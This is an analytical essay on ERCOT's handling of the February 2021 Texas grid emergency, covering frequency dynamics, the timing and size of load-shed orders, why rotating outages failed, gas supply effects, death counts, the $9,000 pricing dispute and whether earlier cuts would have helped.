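This comparison is weaker than it looks because the two rates are averaged over different periods. Working back from their figures, I get about nine seconds for the 1:18 rate and four for the 1:20 rate. Frequency falls fastest at the start, so a shorter period tends to give a higher rate even if the grid has not changed. Ordinary changes in demand can also distort a movement as small as 0.004 Hz. The 133 MW failure is much better evidence of how weak the response had become.

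The size of the grid also mattered. Plants were failing across the southern part of the larger Eastern Interconnection that morning too, but its frequency stayed within the normal range throughout.

### Five orders in forty minutes

ERCOT declared EEA 3 at 1:20 a.m. and immediately told transmission operators to disconnect 1,000 MW of demand. Its rules required cuts if reserves fell to 1,000 MW or frequency stayed below 59.91 Hz for 30 minutes, but neither had happened yet. Reserves had been 1,377 MW two minutes earlier.

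The first cut initially seemed to be enough. Frequency was back at 60 Hz by 1:26, although reserves were still falling. Then plants began to go offline again, with 1,418 MW lost between 1:26 and 1:42, according to Magness's chart. Frequency fell from 59.978 Hz at 1:35 to 59.823 Hz by 1:44. ERCOT ordered a second cut of 1,000 MW at 1:45, 25 minutes after the first.

The next few minutes were the worst of the night for plant failures. Between 1:44 and 1:49, five generators tripped or went to zero, removing 1,712 MW, which was more than ERCOT's minimum reserve of 1,430 MW. The alert levels were reasonably well suited to the gradual shortage of the first hour, but the shortage was now growing rapidly.

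Frequency fell by about 0.31 Hz in those five minutes, to 59.504 Hz. This was a large fall but a slow one compared with what happens in the first seconds after a big plant trips. By the formula for the first instant after a loss, if the spinning machines held 300,000 megawatt-seconds, a fall at that speed needs an average shortage of only about 10 MW:

missing power = (0.313 / 300) × (2 × 300,000) / 60 ≈ 10 MW

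Supply and demand stayed almost equal, but at a lower and lower frequency. After each failure, the remaining plants raised their output where they could, and motors slowed and drew less power. The grid reached a new balance, and then another plant failed. This is how frequency could settle between 59.4 and 59.3 Hz.

The reserve figure did not show operators this clearly. It rose from 1,267 MW at 1:45 to 1,549 MW at 1:49, while frequency fell by almost a third of a hertz. At a frequency error of half a hertz, a typical governor should already have raised its plant's output by a sixth of the plant's capacity, and most spare capacity should have been in use. Either some plants were not responding as they should, or part of the reserve did not exist. FERC and NERC report that some companies that send plant data to ERCOT were not updating their reserve figures promptly, and that ERCOT discovered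 this only after the event.

The lowest reserve reading in their chronology is 1,044 MW, at the moment of lowest frequency, so reserves do not appear to have fallen to ERCOT's 1,000 MW trigger for ordering cuts. They might have done so without the cuts already made, which helped to keep them above it. Still, an operator watching only reserves would have had little warning of how dangerous the situation was.

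At 1:50 ERCOT ordered 3,000 MW of cuts, three times the size of either earlier order. Frequency still fell below 59.4 Hz a minute later and reached its low at 1:54. By then ERCOT had ordered cuts totaling 5,000 MW, but much of that load was still connected.

The demand figures show the delay. The second column below gives the total firm load ERCOT had ordered off by each time, and the third gives the fall in demand since 1:20, calculated from the loads that FERC and NERC report. The last figure is FERC and NERC's own total for the period from the start of EEA 3.

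| Time (a.m.) | Ordered off so far (MW) | Fall in demand (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 1:26 | 1,000 | 416 |
| 1:49 | 2,000 | 1,851 |
| 1:54 | 5,000 | 2,666 |
| 1:57 | 8,500 | 3,802 |
| 2:02 | 10,500 | 6,059 |
| 2:09 | 10,500 | 9,481 |
| 2:15 | 10,500 | 10,745 |

Even these figures overstate the speed of the cuts, because demand also falls when frequency does, and some people were presumably still going to bed. Between 1:49 and 1:54, demand fell by 815 MW and generation fell by 824 MW, so the cuts only kept pace with the failures. The automatic relays that opened at about 1:54 may account for a third of the drop in demand.

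Part of the delay comes from the way an order reaches customers. ERCOT divides each cut among 17 transmission operators according to fixed shares, which Magness lists. Oncor, the largest, takes 36 percent, so its part of the 3,000 MW order was about 1,080 MW. CenterPoint, in Houston, had to cut about 745 MW, and a rural cooperative had the smallest share, about 2 MW. Each operator then had to open enough circuits to reach its number, which takes longer than the seconds in which a governor or a relay acts.

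This made it hard for ERCOT's operators to know how much more load to cut. At 1:55, frequency was 59.306 Hz and they had seen only about half the effect of their earlier orders. They could wait for the rest and risk more plants failing first, or order more cuts and risk cutting too much. They ordered another 3,500 MW of cuts, and a further 2,000 MW at 2:00, although frequency was rising by then.

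Seven more units tripped or reduced their output between 1:57 and 2:01, cutting generation by 1,165 MW. FERC and NERC credit the last two orders with keeping frequency rising despite these losses. Frequency passed 60 Hz at 2:02, while much of the last 5,500 MW was still taking effect.

Demand fell by about another 3,400 MW in the next seven minutes, and frequency rose to 60.094 Hz, above the normal limit of 60.05 Hz. Governors and ERCOT's automatic controls are meant to reduce plants' output when frequency is high, and output fell by about the same amount as demand. The reduction gave plants spare capacity again, and reserves rose from 1,636 to 2,952 MW.

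By 2:30 ERCOT had told utilities to reconnect 1,500 MW, the demand of about 300,000 homes at its own ratio of 200 homes per megawatt. Those homes had been without power for about half an hour. Some of the extra cutting was necessary because ERCOT had to restore its reserves as well as its frequency. If it had stopped cutting when frequency reached 60 Hz, the grid still could not have been relied on to withstand the loss of a large plant. Orders also took ten minutes or more to have their full effect, so ERCOT could not act in time without some overshoot.

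FERC and NERC consider the grid stable at 2:30 a.m., when frequency was 60.062 Hz, reserves were just above 3,000 MW and 9,000 MW was still disconnected. In 2011, the lowest frequency was 59.58 Hz.

### How near the grid came to collapse

The best-known claim about the night is that the Texas grid was 4 minutes and 37 seconds from collapse. Power plants could disconnect after frequency had stayed below 59.4 Hz for nine minutes, and it stayed below that level for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. The claim uses the difference between those two times.

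Public accounts differ on what would have happened if those nine minutes had run out. Magness's slide states only that more generating units would have tripped. According to S&P Global (2021), he told the board that this would have risked a systemwide shutdown and damage to plants. Community Impact reported, citing him, that a statewide blackout would have been "imminent". The slide's claim, the most limited of the three, has the best evidence behind it.

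FERC and NERC similarly treat it as certain that about 17,000 MW would have been lost after nine minutes of low frequency, but treat a total blackout only as possible. Engineers can look up the relay settings that would have caused the loss, but whether a blackout followed would have depended on how the rest of the grid responded, which nobody observed.

Frequency climbed back above 59.4 Hz at 1:55, in the same minute as the order to cut 3,500 MW. Given how long the other orders took, the recovery probably came more from the 3,000 MW of cuts that ERCOT had ordered five minutes earlier, which were already under way when frequency was at its lowest. The time left in the nine-minute countdown therefore shows how much more delay the grid could have tolerated, rather than predicting a collapse at about 2 a.m.

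The margin was still narrow. The recovery would have come later or not at all if utilities had taken a few minutes longer to open their circuits, or if another group of plants had failed as quickly as those at 1:44. The failures between 1:57 and 2:01 show that another such loss was a realistic possibility.

But a larger shortage would also have pushed frequency lower, and at 59.304 Hz it was already just above 59.3 Hz, the setting for the first block of customer relays. Some of those relays did open, cutting about 276 MW, even though the recorded frequency never quite reached 59.3 Hz. FERC and NERC attribute this to how close frequency came to the setting. The full first block, at 5 percent of demand, would have cut about 3,080 MW, slightly more than ERCOT ordered at 1:50. For the nine minutes to expire, frequency therefore had to stay between 59.3 and 59.4 Hz, or the relays had to fail to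 raise it above 59.4 Hz.

The automatic cuts existed for this situation, and a further fall in frequency would have set them off within a fraction of a second. This is the best reason to doubt that collapse was as close as the headlines suggested. But in *Response to Post-Hearing Questions*, his written answers to a congressional committee, Magness (2021) wrote that it was "not clear" that the relays that trigger them would have protected such a stressed system from further collapse. He had an interest in showing that ERCOT's orders were necessary, but the federal inquiry raised the same doubt.

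Its concern was a single large failure while reserves were low. If one of the South Texas nuclear units, at about 1,375 MW, had tripped at 1:54, frequency would have begun to fall at about 0.14 Hz per second, given the grid's 300,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy, and would have crossed 59.3 Hz almost at once. The first relay block would then have cut more than twice as much demand as the generation lost. That would probably have stopped the fall, but FERC and NERC mention that it could also have pushed frequency far above 60 Hz and local voltages too high, either of which can trip more plants.

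The full 17,000 MW was about 28 percent of total generation at 1:54, while the relays had to cover at least 25 percent of demand. If all those plants had disconnected at once, the same formula gives an initial fall in frequency of 1.5 to 2 Hz per second across the range of inertia recorded during the event. The true rate would have been higher, because the grid would also have lost the plants' rotating energy.

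At that speed, frequency would fall from 59.4 Hz to 57.5 Hz, where every remaining plant may trip at once, in little more than a second. The relays could take up to half a second to act, so the last block of customers, set to disconnect at 58.5 Hz, might have dropped off just as frequency reached 57.5 Hz. Disconnecting the first two blocks would have slowed the fall somewhat, but it is hard to be confident that the grid would have survived.

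This calculation assumes that the plants would have disconnected at the same time. But nine minutes was only the minimum delay, and owners could choose a longer one. If the plants had disconnected over a minute instead of a second, the relays and the manual cuts already in progress would have had time to take effect between losses.

Plants were also tripping for reasons unrelated to the nine-minute delay. FERC and NERC found that coal plants lost about 1,769 MW and gas plants 2,190 MW because frequency was too low or was changing too fast. In one case, rapidly changing frequency disturbed a coal unit's boiler controls, boiler pressure rose too high, and the unit went offline, removing 933 MW. ERCOT's updated outage figures, attached to Magness's answers, still list 1,262 MW as out for frequency-related reasons at 8 a.m. on 16 February.

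So failing plants were already lowering the frequency, and the low frequency was making more plants fail, a process that could have ended in a blackout. These losses came to nearly 4,000 MW, close to a quarter of the 17,000 MW that the relays might have disconnected later. The popular claim was, if anything, too reassuring, because it implied that the grid was safe until the frequency had been below 59.4 Hz for nine minutes.

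It is also uncertain how many people a failure would have affected. Magness told Congress that a blackout of the whole grid would probably have lasted several days to several weeks, less than the weeks or months that ERCOT officials had mentioned during the storm. But the relays might have stopped a collapse partway, leaving some areas with power. FERC and NERC write that "only a detailed dynamic simulation" could show how far a blackout would have spread if the automatic cuts had begun in earnest. Such a simulation calculates how each generator, relay and block of demand reacts to the others in each fraction of a second.

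The accuracy of its answer would depend on its models of the power plants. The reliability standards allowed plant owners in Texas to check those models against disturbances in which frequency fell by as little as 0.1 Hz, to 59.9 Hz. On 15 February it fell by 0.7 Hz, and FERC and NERC caution that a model that works at 59.9 Hz may not represent the same plant near 59.3 Hz. Such a model could miss equipment like the boiler that tripped the 933 MW coal unit.

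## Why the rotating outages did not rotate, 15 to 19 February 2021

The grid was stable again by 2:30 a.m. on 15 February, but plants kept failing through the day while the cold drove up demand for heating. By 7 p.m. ERCOT had ordered utilities to keep 20,000 MW of demand off the grid. It did not tell them to reconnect the last customers until 11:55 p.m. on 17 February, about 70.5 hours after its first order.

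FERC and NERC found that an average of 34,000 MW of generation, nearly half of Sunday evening's record demand, was unavailable from the morning of 15 February to the early afternoon of 17 February. The alert system has no step above level 3, so ERCOT could only order more cuts or keep the existing ones in place. The utilities had planned for short outages that moved from one neighbourhood to the next.

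Austin Energy, the city-owned utility, cut power to about 200,000 customers at about 2 a.m. and told them they were part of a rolling blackout, according to the Austin Monitor, a local news site. Later that day its general manager, Jackie Sargent, said the same customers might have no power until sometime on Tuesday. The utility explained on its website that it had no other non-critical circuits to switch off in their place.

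In 2011 Austin Energy had to cut 158 MW for six hours, Sargent said in remarks reported by the Austin Monitor (2021), but in 2021 it had to cut more than 700 MW for three days. The 2021 cut matches its fixed share of ERCOT's orders, since 3.54 percent of 20,000 MW is 708 MW.

### The arithmetic of taking turns

Rotation works only if a utility can switch off many more circuits than it needs to switch off at once. Without the blackouts, demand in ERCOT's area would have reached about 76,800 MW on 16 February, so 75,000 MW is a reasonable round figure for demand in the worst hours.

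A quarter of that load, 18,750 MW, had to be kept for the automatic relays. The Public Utility Commission of Texas's *Load Shed Protocols for the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) Region* (2022) reports that many transmission operators have 20 to 30 percent of their load on critical circuits. If the figure for the whole grid were 25 percent, another 18,750 MW would be unavailable, leaving 37,500 MW.

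Utilities also avoid cutting power to two other groups of customers. Dense city centres often draw power from several circuits at once, so opening one circuit disconnects nobody. Refineries and large factories connect directly to the transmission system, and a sudden loss of power can make their processes dangerous. In a late 2021 ERCOT survey, utilities reported that only 26,323 MW of 75,000 MW lay outside all four categories.

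If that load shares a cut equally, a simple formula gives the time each customer has power between outages:

time with power = length of outage × (available load − cut) / cut

The table applies it to half-hour outages, a common target among the utilities, and uses 26,323 MW throughout, although the real figure varies with demand.

| Cut ordered (MW) | Share of available load off at once | Time with power between outages |
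|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | 12 hours 40 minutes |
| 4,000 | 15% | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| 10,500 | 40% | 45 minutes |
| 20,000 | 76% | 9 minutes |

The 4,000 MW row matches the largest cut in 2011. Half-hour turns were practical then, but not at 20,000 MW. According to the survey, utilities could disconnect 5,796 MW within five minutes and 14,385 MW within fifteen, so they could not have swapped that many circuits on a nine-minute schedule. Some control rooms had software that chose and rotated the circuits automatically, but in others staff had to open them one at a time.

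Longer turns would have been easier to manage. With the same figures, a customer could have gone six hours without power and then had it for almost two. That would have been miserable in freezing weather but better than days without power, so the statewide totals alone do not explain the longest outages.

Part of the reason is that each transmission operator must take a fixed share of any cut, regardless of how many circuits it can spare. A cut of 20,000 MW from 75,000 MW takes about 27 percent of the load. The 19 operators surveyed had between 25 and 65 percent of their load available for cuts in winter. With half-hour outages, the operator at 65 percent could have given its customers 43 minutes of power between outages. Two operators, at 25 and 26 percent, would have missed their targets even if they had switched off every available circuit.

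These figures describe the grid some months after the storm. Fewer gas facilities had critical status in February, so the utilities may have had somewhat more load they could cut, but ice and fallen lines had put some circuits out of use.

Reconnecting customers was also difficult. Electric heaters in different homes normally switch on and off at different times, but after a long outage they all start together, causing a surge that engineers call cold load pickup. If a circuit that usually draws 5 MW briefly draws 10 MW when it comes back, the utility must disconnect two ordinary 5 MW circuits to reconnect it, and the surge may trip the circuit's own protection. The utilities told ERCOT that cold load pickup could interfere with rotation. It gave operators a reason to leave a cold neighbourhood off, but doing so made the eventual surge worse.

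Power was also kept on or cut off for whole circuits, so every home that shared a circuit with a hospital or police station could keep power while a similar street nearby stayed dark. Austin's public radio station, KUT (2021), reported that many residents were in the cold for days while some neighbourhoods on "critical" circuits never lost power. KUT (2021) later reported that by November Austin Energy could use devices that split a circuit of 100 homes into two groups of 50. An Austin Energy official would not say definitively whether this and other changes had left the city better prepared for a similar storm.

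### Using the circuits reserved for relays

Some utilities ran out of ordinary circuits to switch off and began switching off those with underfrequency relays. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), a presentation of the inquiry's preliminary findings, links this to the size and length of the cuts, which ranged from 14 to 28 percent of ERCOT's peak load on 15 and 16 February.

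Under the rules set out in ERCOT's *PRS Report* (2021), utilities were to avoid opening relay circuits by hand where possible, since each one they opened left less load for the relays to disconnect. The loss of protection depended on how much relay load the grid had to spare. Relays must cover at least 25 percent of the load still connected, so cutting other circuits reduces the amount required. Suppose relays cover 18,750 MW of a 75,000 MW grid, exactly 25 percent. After utilities cut 20,000 MW from other circuits, relays cover 34 percent of the remaining 55,000 MW. The requirement has fallen to 13,750 MW, so in principle utilities could cut 5,000 MW from relay circuits and still meet it.

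NERC's *Managing Underfrequency Load Shed Obligations and Service to Critical Loads* (2022) reports that several transmission operators had an even larger surplus of circuits on underfrequency relays, which carried as much as 60 percent of their remaining load. In several instances ERCOT, as reliability coordinator, approved using some of these circuits for manual cuts.

Having too much load on relay circuits increases the risk of pushing frequency too high. The first relay step is meant to disconnect 5 percent of load. If an operator's relay circuits covered 60 percent of its load, divided among the steps in the usual proportions, that step would disconnect 12 percent.

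A utility with a large surplus could have used some relay circuits without giving up required protection, and this might have made the grid safer. But the 60 percent figure comes from several operators and does not show what every part of the state had left. A control room also needs live readings from its relay circuits to know how large the surplus is. In December 2021 the PUC approved a rule that lets utilities cut relay load by hand as long as they keep the required 25 percent.

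The surplus relay circuits would have helped only modestly with rotation. In the survey's 75,000 MW case, they added 3,716 MW to the available load, but a cut of 20,000 MW would still have kept two-thirds of that larger total off at any time.

### Why so many plants stayed off

The cuts could end only when plants returned or demand fell. FERC and NERC counted 4,124 outages, reductions in output and failed starts at 1,045 generating units between 8 and 20 February. Freezing equipment caused 44.2 percent of them and fuel problems 31.4 percent. Mechanical and electrical failures caused another 21 percent, and these also became more common as temperatures fell.

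Those percentages cover Texas and two neighbouring grids. They are based on the number of events rather than megawatts, so a small reduction at a wind farm counts as much as the loss of a large coal unit. In ERCOT's area alone, freezing caused about 48 percent of the events.

Many of the parts that froze were small. Plants measure pressure, flow and water level through sensing lines, narrow tubes that often hold standing water. If the water freezes, the instrument gives a false reading, and the control system may shut down a plant that could have kept running. One Texas coal unit tripped at 577 MW because frozen lines gave a false reading of too much water in its steam drum. Another fell from 932 to 360 MW after a sensing line froze and a pressure transmitter failed.

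Ice also built up on wind turbine blades, and some turbines shut down automatically at their temperature limits. ERCOT had expected about 7,070 MW from wind at the winter peak. Over the three main days of cuts it received an average of 3,100 MW, and at one point only about 500 MW. The shortfall of roughly 4,000 MW mattered but was small compared with the 34,000 MW of generation of all kinds that was unavailable.

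Severe cold only partly explains why equipment froze. Across the three grids, 81 percent of the freeze-related outages happened at temperatures above the unit's stated design minimum. Some ratings ignored wind and freezing rain, which can chill exposed equipment much faster than still, dry air. FERC and NERC estimate that protecting instruments, sensing lines and turbine blades could have reduced the affected capacity in ERCOT by 67 percent, apparently counting only freeze-related outages.

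Natural gas accounted for 87 percent of the fuel problems. Texas gas production reached its lowest point on 17 February, at 70.1 percent below its January average, compared with a fall of 22 percent in the 2011 freeze. Wells froze, operators shut others in advance to protect them, and icy roads kept crews from removing the fluids that wells produce along with gas. Contract terms made the shortage worse for power plants, because only 29 percent of the gas-fired units with fuel-supply outages had firm contracts for both the gas and its pipeline transport.

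### When the cuts reached the gas supply

As the 2011 inquiry had warned, cutting power to gas facilities can reduce the fuel that reaches power plants. If those plants then fail, ERCOT may have to order more cuts.

Most of the production and processing facilities that FERC and NERC surveyed lacked critical status. The state's application form probably contributed, since it said it did not cover "field services", which could have deterred gas producers from applying. ERCOT did not anticipate that its orders would reduce the gas supply.

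The first two alert levels may have contributed as well. Texas RE's *Update on Winter 2021 Event* (2021) notes that some of the demand response ERCOT had bought came from gas-related loads. These customers had agreed to stop using power in an emergency, when the grid might need their gas.

FERC and NERC conclude that the size of the effect is unknown, because ice and fallen lines cut power to gas facilities at the same time as the utilities did, and the producers' data did not separate the two causes. FERC's announcement of the findings, *Final Report February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations*, also leaves both explanations open.

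Freezing and other direct effects of the weather caused 58 percent of the fall in gas production between 8 and 20 February. The full report attributes 23.5 percent to loss of power in one passage and 21.5 percent in another. American City and County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures* quotes the lower figure. Both figures include outages caused by storm damage as well as deliberate cuts, so the deliberate cuts directly caused less than a quarter of the decline.

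By 14 February, before ERCOT began ordering power cuts, fuel problems had already affected 60 percent of the gas-fired units that would have them. In the gas day that ran from 9 a.m. on 14 February to 9 a.m. on 15 February, loss of power caused 18.1 percent of the decline in gas production, although ERCOT was ordering cuts for only the last seven hours and 40 minutes. That share rose to 21.6 percent on 17 February, the worst day. At processing plants the share rose more, from 15 percent before the cuts to 21 percent on 17 February.

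The deliberate cuts therefore did not start the gas shortage and were probably not its main cause, but they could still have made a large difference to the grid. On 17 February, production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana was about 21 billion cubic feet a day below normal. If 21.6 percent of that loss was power-related, it comes to 4.5 billion. An efficient gas plant burns roughly 7,300 cubic feet per megawatt-hour, so if deliberate cuts caused only a tenth of the power-related loss, the missing gas could have supplied about 2,600 MW of generation.

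That is an illustration rather than an estimate, because some of the lost production was outside Texas, homes also needed gas for heating, and some plants that might have burned the gas were frozen. But it shows why even a small percentage of the gas decline could have mattered to an operator trying to restore power.

Denton, a city north of Dallas, had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations after it lost its gas supply.

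### Who lost power and how many died

The usual figure of 4.5 million people without power is probably too low. At ERCOT's ratio of 200 homes per megawatt, 20,000 MW would supply 4 million homes, and most homes have more than one person. Other accounts give 4.5 million as the number of homes and businesses, which is more plausible.

In March 2021, the University of Houston's Hobby School of Public Affairs published a survey of residents of the counties on ERCOT's grid. Of those surveyed, 69 percent had lost power at some point between 14 and 20 February, for an average of 42 hours. An average that long is hard to reconcile with cuts that rotated as planned, even though people's recollections of an outage are imprecise.

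Carvallo and colleagues, in *Frozen Out in Texas* (2021), compared satellite images of night-time lights with census data. Areas with a high share of minority residents were more than four times as likely to lose power as predominantly white areas, and income did not explain the difference. The study does not establish that utilities chose circuits by race, because the images do not show whether a utility opened a circuit or ice brought it down, and the location of hospitals and other critical customers affects which neighbourhoods keep power. Rotation is supposed to spread the outages across circuits, so once it failed, any unevenness in the choice of circuits lasted for days.

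Austin residents who relied on Spanish-language alerts also had less warning. According to The Austin Chronicle (2021), the city sent its first alert in English on 11 February but its first in Spanish only on 15 February, the day the cuts began. Austin Energy cut power to nearly 40 percent of its customers that day.

People without heat turned to dangerous ways of keeping warm. In the Houston area, carbon monoxide from a car left running in the garage killed a mother and her seven-year-old daughter. A grandmother and three children died in a house fire while trying to keep warm with a wood-burning fireplace. Others died of hypothermia or of medical conditions that the cold made worse. More than 14 million people had to boil their drinking water because burst pipes and power failures had lowered water pressure.

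The published death tolls differ mainly because of their dates and methods. FERC and NERC took their figure of at least 210 from a July 2021 press report. The Texas health department's final count was 246. The department relied on medical examiners, doctors and death certificates to link each death to the storm, and it classed 148 deaths as directly caused by the storm, 92 as indirectly caused and 6 as possibly caused. Almost two-thirds of the 246 died of hypothermia.

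That method can miss someone whose heart failed in an unheated home if nobody recorded the cold as a cause. BuzzFeed News (2021) instead compared deaths in Texas in the week ending 20 February with the number expected from earlier years, and estimated 702 excess deaths, with a range of 426 to 978. This approach can count deaths that the certificates missed, but it cannot identify the individual victims. It also depends on an estimate of deaths in a normal week, which was difficult to make during the Covid-19 pandemic.

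The true toll was therefore probably well above 246, but none of the counts shows how many people died because of ERCOT's orders. They also include deaths in traffic accidents on icy roads and in homes that lost power through storm damage. The length of the outages must have mattered a great deal, since a house rarely becomes dangerously cold in half an hour. In Travis County, which includes most of Austin, two-thirds of the 28 people officially counted as storm deaths were 60 or older.

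### How ERCOT ended the emergency

People needed less electricity for heating when the weather turned milder on 17 February, so ERCOT could reduce the cuts before many plants had returned. More generation came back that evening, and at 11:55 p.m. ERCOT told utilities to reconnect all the remaining load.

On 18 February some homes were still without power while they waited for repairs to ice damage, and crews had to restore some circuits by hand. Large industrial sites also took time to restart.

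ERCOT stayed at EEA 3 for 33 hours after ordering the last customers reconnected. It remained there throughout 18 February, moved down to EEA 2 at 9 a.m. on 19 February and returned to normal operations at 10:35 a.m. NERC's definition allows an operator to stay at EEA 3 if it may soon have to cut customers again, and many plants were still out. The delay in lowering the alert level also affected the price of electricity.

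### The dispute over the $9,000 price

Prices in ERCOT's wholesale market normally rise as reserves run low. On 15 February the pricing software treated load shedding as an ordinary fall in demand. Cutting customers off restored some reserves, so the price at times fell to about $1,200 per megawatt-hour, far below the $9,000 limit, while millions of people had no power. The PUC ordered ERCOT that day to make prices reflect the load being shed, and ERCOT set them at the limit.

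The order had a sensible economic rationale, since a high price rewards any plant that can run and gives large customers a reason to stay offline. But the shortage was mainly caused by plants that were frozen or had no gas, and these could not respond to the price. Electricity in ERCOT's market cost $10.3 billion on 16 February alone, compared with $9.8 billion in the whole of 2020.

ERCOT kept the price at $9,000 until 9 a.m. on 19 February, when it left EEA 3. Potomac Economics, the independent monitor of the Texas market, objected in March that the reason for the pricing order had ended with the load shedding. It asked the PUC to correct prices for the 33 hours after the load shedding ended and put the excess cost at $16 billion. At an average demand of 50,000 MW, electricity at $9,000 would have cost about $15 billion over that period, so the monitor's figure is the right order of magnitude.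 A correction would have moved much less money, because many companies had fixed their prices in earlier contracts.

ERCOT defended the delay as a precaution. Its managers feared that if the price fell, industrial customers would resume using power too quickly and ERCOT would have to order cuts again. In a bankruptcy trial in 2022, Magness testified that the PUC's chair had told him the governor wanted no more rotating outages. The governor's office denied that the governor had been involved in the pricing decision.

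The PUC declined to change the prices. Arthur D'Andrea, who had just become its chair, argued in March 2021 that companies had already traded on those prices and that a correction would hurt some firms in ways the commission could not foresee. Brazos Electric, a power cooperative, had filed for bankruptcy a few days earlier after ERCOT sent it a bill it could not pay. Some households whose contracts followed the wholesale price owed more than $5,000 for five days of electricity.

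Luminant, a large power producer, challenged the PUC's orders in court. In March 2023 an appeals court in Austin ruled that the commission had exceeded its powers, because state law required it to rely on competition as far as feasible and it had effectively set the price itself. The Texas Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 2024, holding that the law also made the PUC responsible for keeping the grid reliable and that the orders were within its authority.

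The case concerned the PUC's power to issue the orders, whereas the monitor had complained about how long ERCOT applied them. The monitor had the better argument on that narrower point, because the PUC had justified the price by the load being shed and ERCOT was no longer shedding any. Companies also had little prospect of recovering the money from ERCOT itself. In June 2023, in a case that included a claim by San Antonio's city-owned utility over the storm, the Texas Supreme Court had ruled five to four that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which shields state bodies from most lawsuits.

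## What the inquiries found and whether cuts should have come sooner

In their federal inquiry, FERC and NERC found that operators at ERCOT and the two neighbouring grids "correctly implemented energy emergency measures", including orders to cut off customers, and responded promptly throughout the storm. They put the blame on power plants that were unprepared for the cold and on the shortage of natural gas.

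In Texas, frozen equipment was by far the larger of those two causes. At noon on 15 February, it had taken out 29,680 MW of ERCOT's nameplate capacity (the output that plants are rated to produce), compared with 4,194 MW for fuel problems. An early account by Des (2021), a blogger who reposted slides that ERCOT had shown Texas legislators on 25 February, wrongly attributed most of the loss to limited gas supplies.

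In the same slides, ERCOT said it had used controlled outages to prevent a statewide blackout, but that doesn't show whether it waited too long to start them. A study by 12 faculty members and researchers at the University of Texas at Austin doesn't help much with that question either. They had access to confidential data, according to UT Austin's *New Data on February Texas Blackouts Reveals Unprecedented Impact*. But in Fox 7 Austin's *UT Austin researchers report on what went wrong during winter storm*, Carey King of the university's Energy Institute described the result as "mostly focused on recapping the events."

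The federal verdict has to be read alongside the rules of the time. NERC's standards set no time limit for load shedding. ERCOT's operating guides gave operators 30 minutes to bring reserves back to 1,000 MW, and recorded reserves never fell that low. Operators could have followed both sets of rules and the grid could still have collapsed.

FERC and NERC criticize the preparations more strongly. About 82 percent of the companies that had declared to ERCOT that they were ready for winter had at least one generating unit fail or reduce its output because of freezing. Another 26 units had no winter plan. ERCOT's rules required plans but set no minimum content for them and no deadline for owners to finish the work.

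The seasonal forecasts were also far too optimistic. ERCOT expected to have 50 percent more capacity than it would need at the winter peak. Its extreme demand forecast, which was meant to have only a one-in-ten chance of being exceeded, was 14.3 percent too low. Utilities' plans for cutting off customers assumed much smaller and shorter emergencies.

### Reserves that may not have existed

Most of ERCOT's alert triggers depended on plants' reserve figures, which some companies had been slow to update. If those figures were too high, actual reserves fell to each trigger level before ERCOT's screens showed it.

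When ERCOT declared EEA 2 at 1:07 a.m., its systems showed reserves of 1,761 MW. If the true figure was even 350 MW lower, the grid had already passed the trigger for EEA 3, and ERCOT unknowingly declared that level at least 13 minutes late. The companies that sent the data would then be partly at fault for any delay.

Reserves also stayed low long after the early-morning crisis. FERC and NERC report that reserves were below 1,430 MW, the minimum needed to cover the loss of the largest unit, for about 4.5 hours on 15 February, 1.9 hours on 16 February and 0.7 hours on 17 February. At most 45 minutes of the 4.5 hours can have come before frequency recovered at 2:02 a.m., so for more than three and a half hours later that day, the failure of one nuclear unit might have triggered automatic cuts.

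ERCOT could have raised its reserves by cutting off more people. An extra 500 MW would have meant disconnecting about 100,000 more homes in freezing weather, when some utilities had no ordinary circuits left to switch off. ERCOT accepted more risk to the whole grid to keep those homes connected. That may have been the right choice, but the federal inquiry hardly discussed it in reaching its verdict.

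### The case for cutting more at 1:20

FERC and NERC do not fault the timing of the cuts, but they write that ERCOT's early measures, including "small blocks" of load shedding, "could not keep up" with the failing plants. The first two orders may have been too small.

At 1:18 a.m. reserves were 923 MW below the 2,300 MW target, and at 1:20 ERCOT ordered a cut of 1,000 MW. At 1:45 reserves were 1,033 MW short, and it ordered another 1,000 MW. Each order roughly matched the shortage on the operators' screens, whether or not they calculated it that way. Neither left much margin for plants that would fail while utilities were still opening circuits. Plants had been failing at about 2,000 MW an hour since 10 p.m., so 1,000 MW covered only half an hour of further losses at that rate.

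Suppose ERCOT had ordered 3,000 MW at 1:20 instead. The readings from later that night allow a rough estimate of the effect. Between 1:44 and 1:49, plants producing 1,712 MW failed, demand fell by about 285 MW, and frequency dropped by 0.313 Hz. The grid therefore lost a tenth of a hertz for about every 456 MW of shortage:

(1,712 − 285) / 3.13 ≈ 456 MW per 0.1 Hz

At that ratio, another 2,000 MW of cuts would have kept frequency about 0.44 Hz higher. The lowest point would have been near 59.74 Hz instead of 59.304 Hz, and the nine-minute countdown at the power plants would not have started.

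This is a straight-line estimate from five minutes of data, and a simulation of the grid could give quite a different figure. ERCOT might also have ordered smaller cuts later if the first had been larger. But even a quarter of the estimated effect would have kept frequency above 59.4 Hz. The estimate also leaves out any plants that a steadier frequency might have kept running.

A larger first cut would have withheld far less electricity than a total blackout. ERCOT ordered another 1,000 MW of cuts at 1:45 and 3,000 MW at 1:50 anyway, so the larger first order would have disconnected about 400,000 homes 25 to 30 minutes sooner, leaving a little over 900 megawatt-hours undelivered. A total blackout lasting three days, at an average demand of 50,000 MW, would have left 3.6 million megawatt-hours undelivered. On those figures, the larger cut was worth making if it lowered the chance of a total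 blackout by more than about one in 4,000.

The calculation assigns the same value to every megawatt-hour, which is wrong for someone on a home ventilator. But the two outcomes are so far apart that assigning a much higher value to the power lost in the early outages would not reverse the result.

### The case for waiting

The operators did not know at 1:20 that conditions would get worse. On Sunday evening reserves had recovered without an alert. Demand was falling as people went to bed, and would normally keep falling for some hours. ERCOT had already gone further than its rules required, since neither threshold for ordering cuts had been met.

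The first cut initially appeared to work. Frequency was back at 60 Hz by 1:26, and the reserve figure rose from 1,281 MW to 1,694 MW by 1:35, well above the trigger for EEA 3, before falling to 1,267 MW ten minutes later. At 1:35, an operator who had ordered a 3,000 MW cut would have seemed to have blacked out 400,000 homes unnecessarily.

ERCOT also had precedents for waiting to cut power. In the alerts of 2014 and 2019, the shortage eased before ERCOT had to disconnect anyone. A rule to cut customers off at the first alert would have caused needless outages each time.

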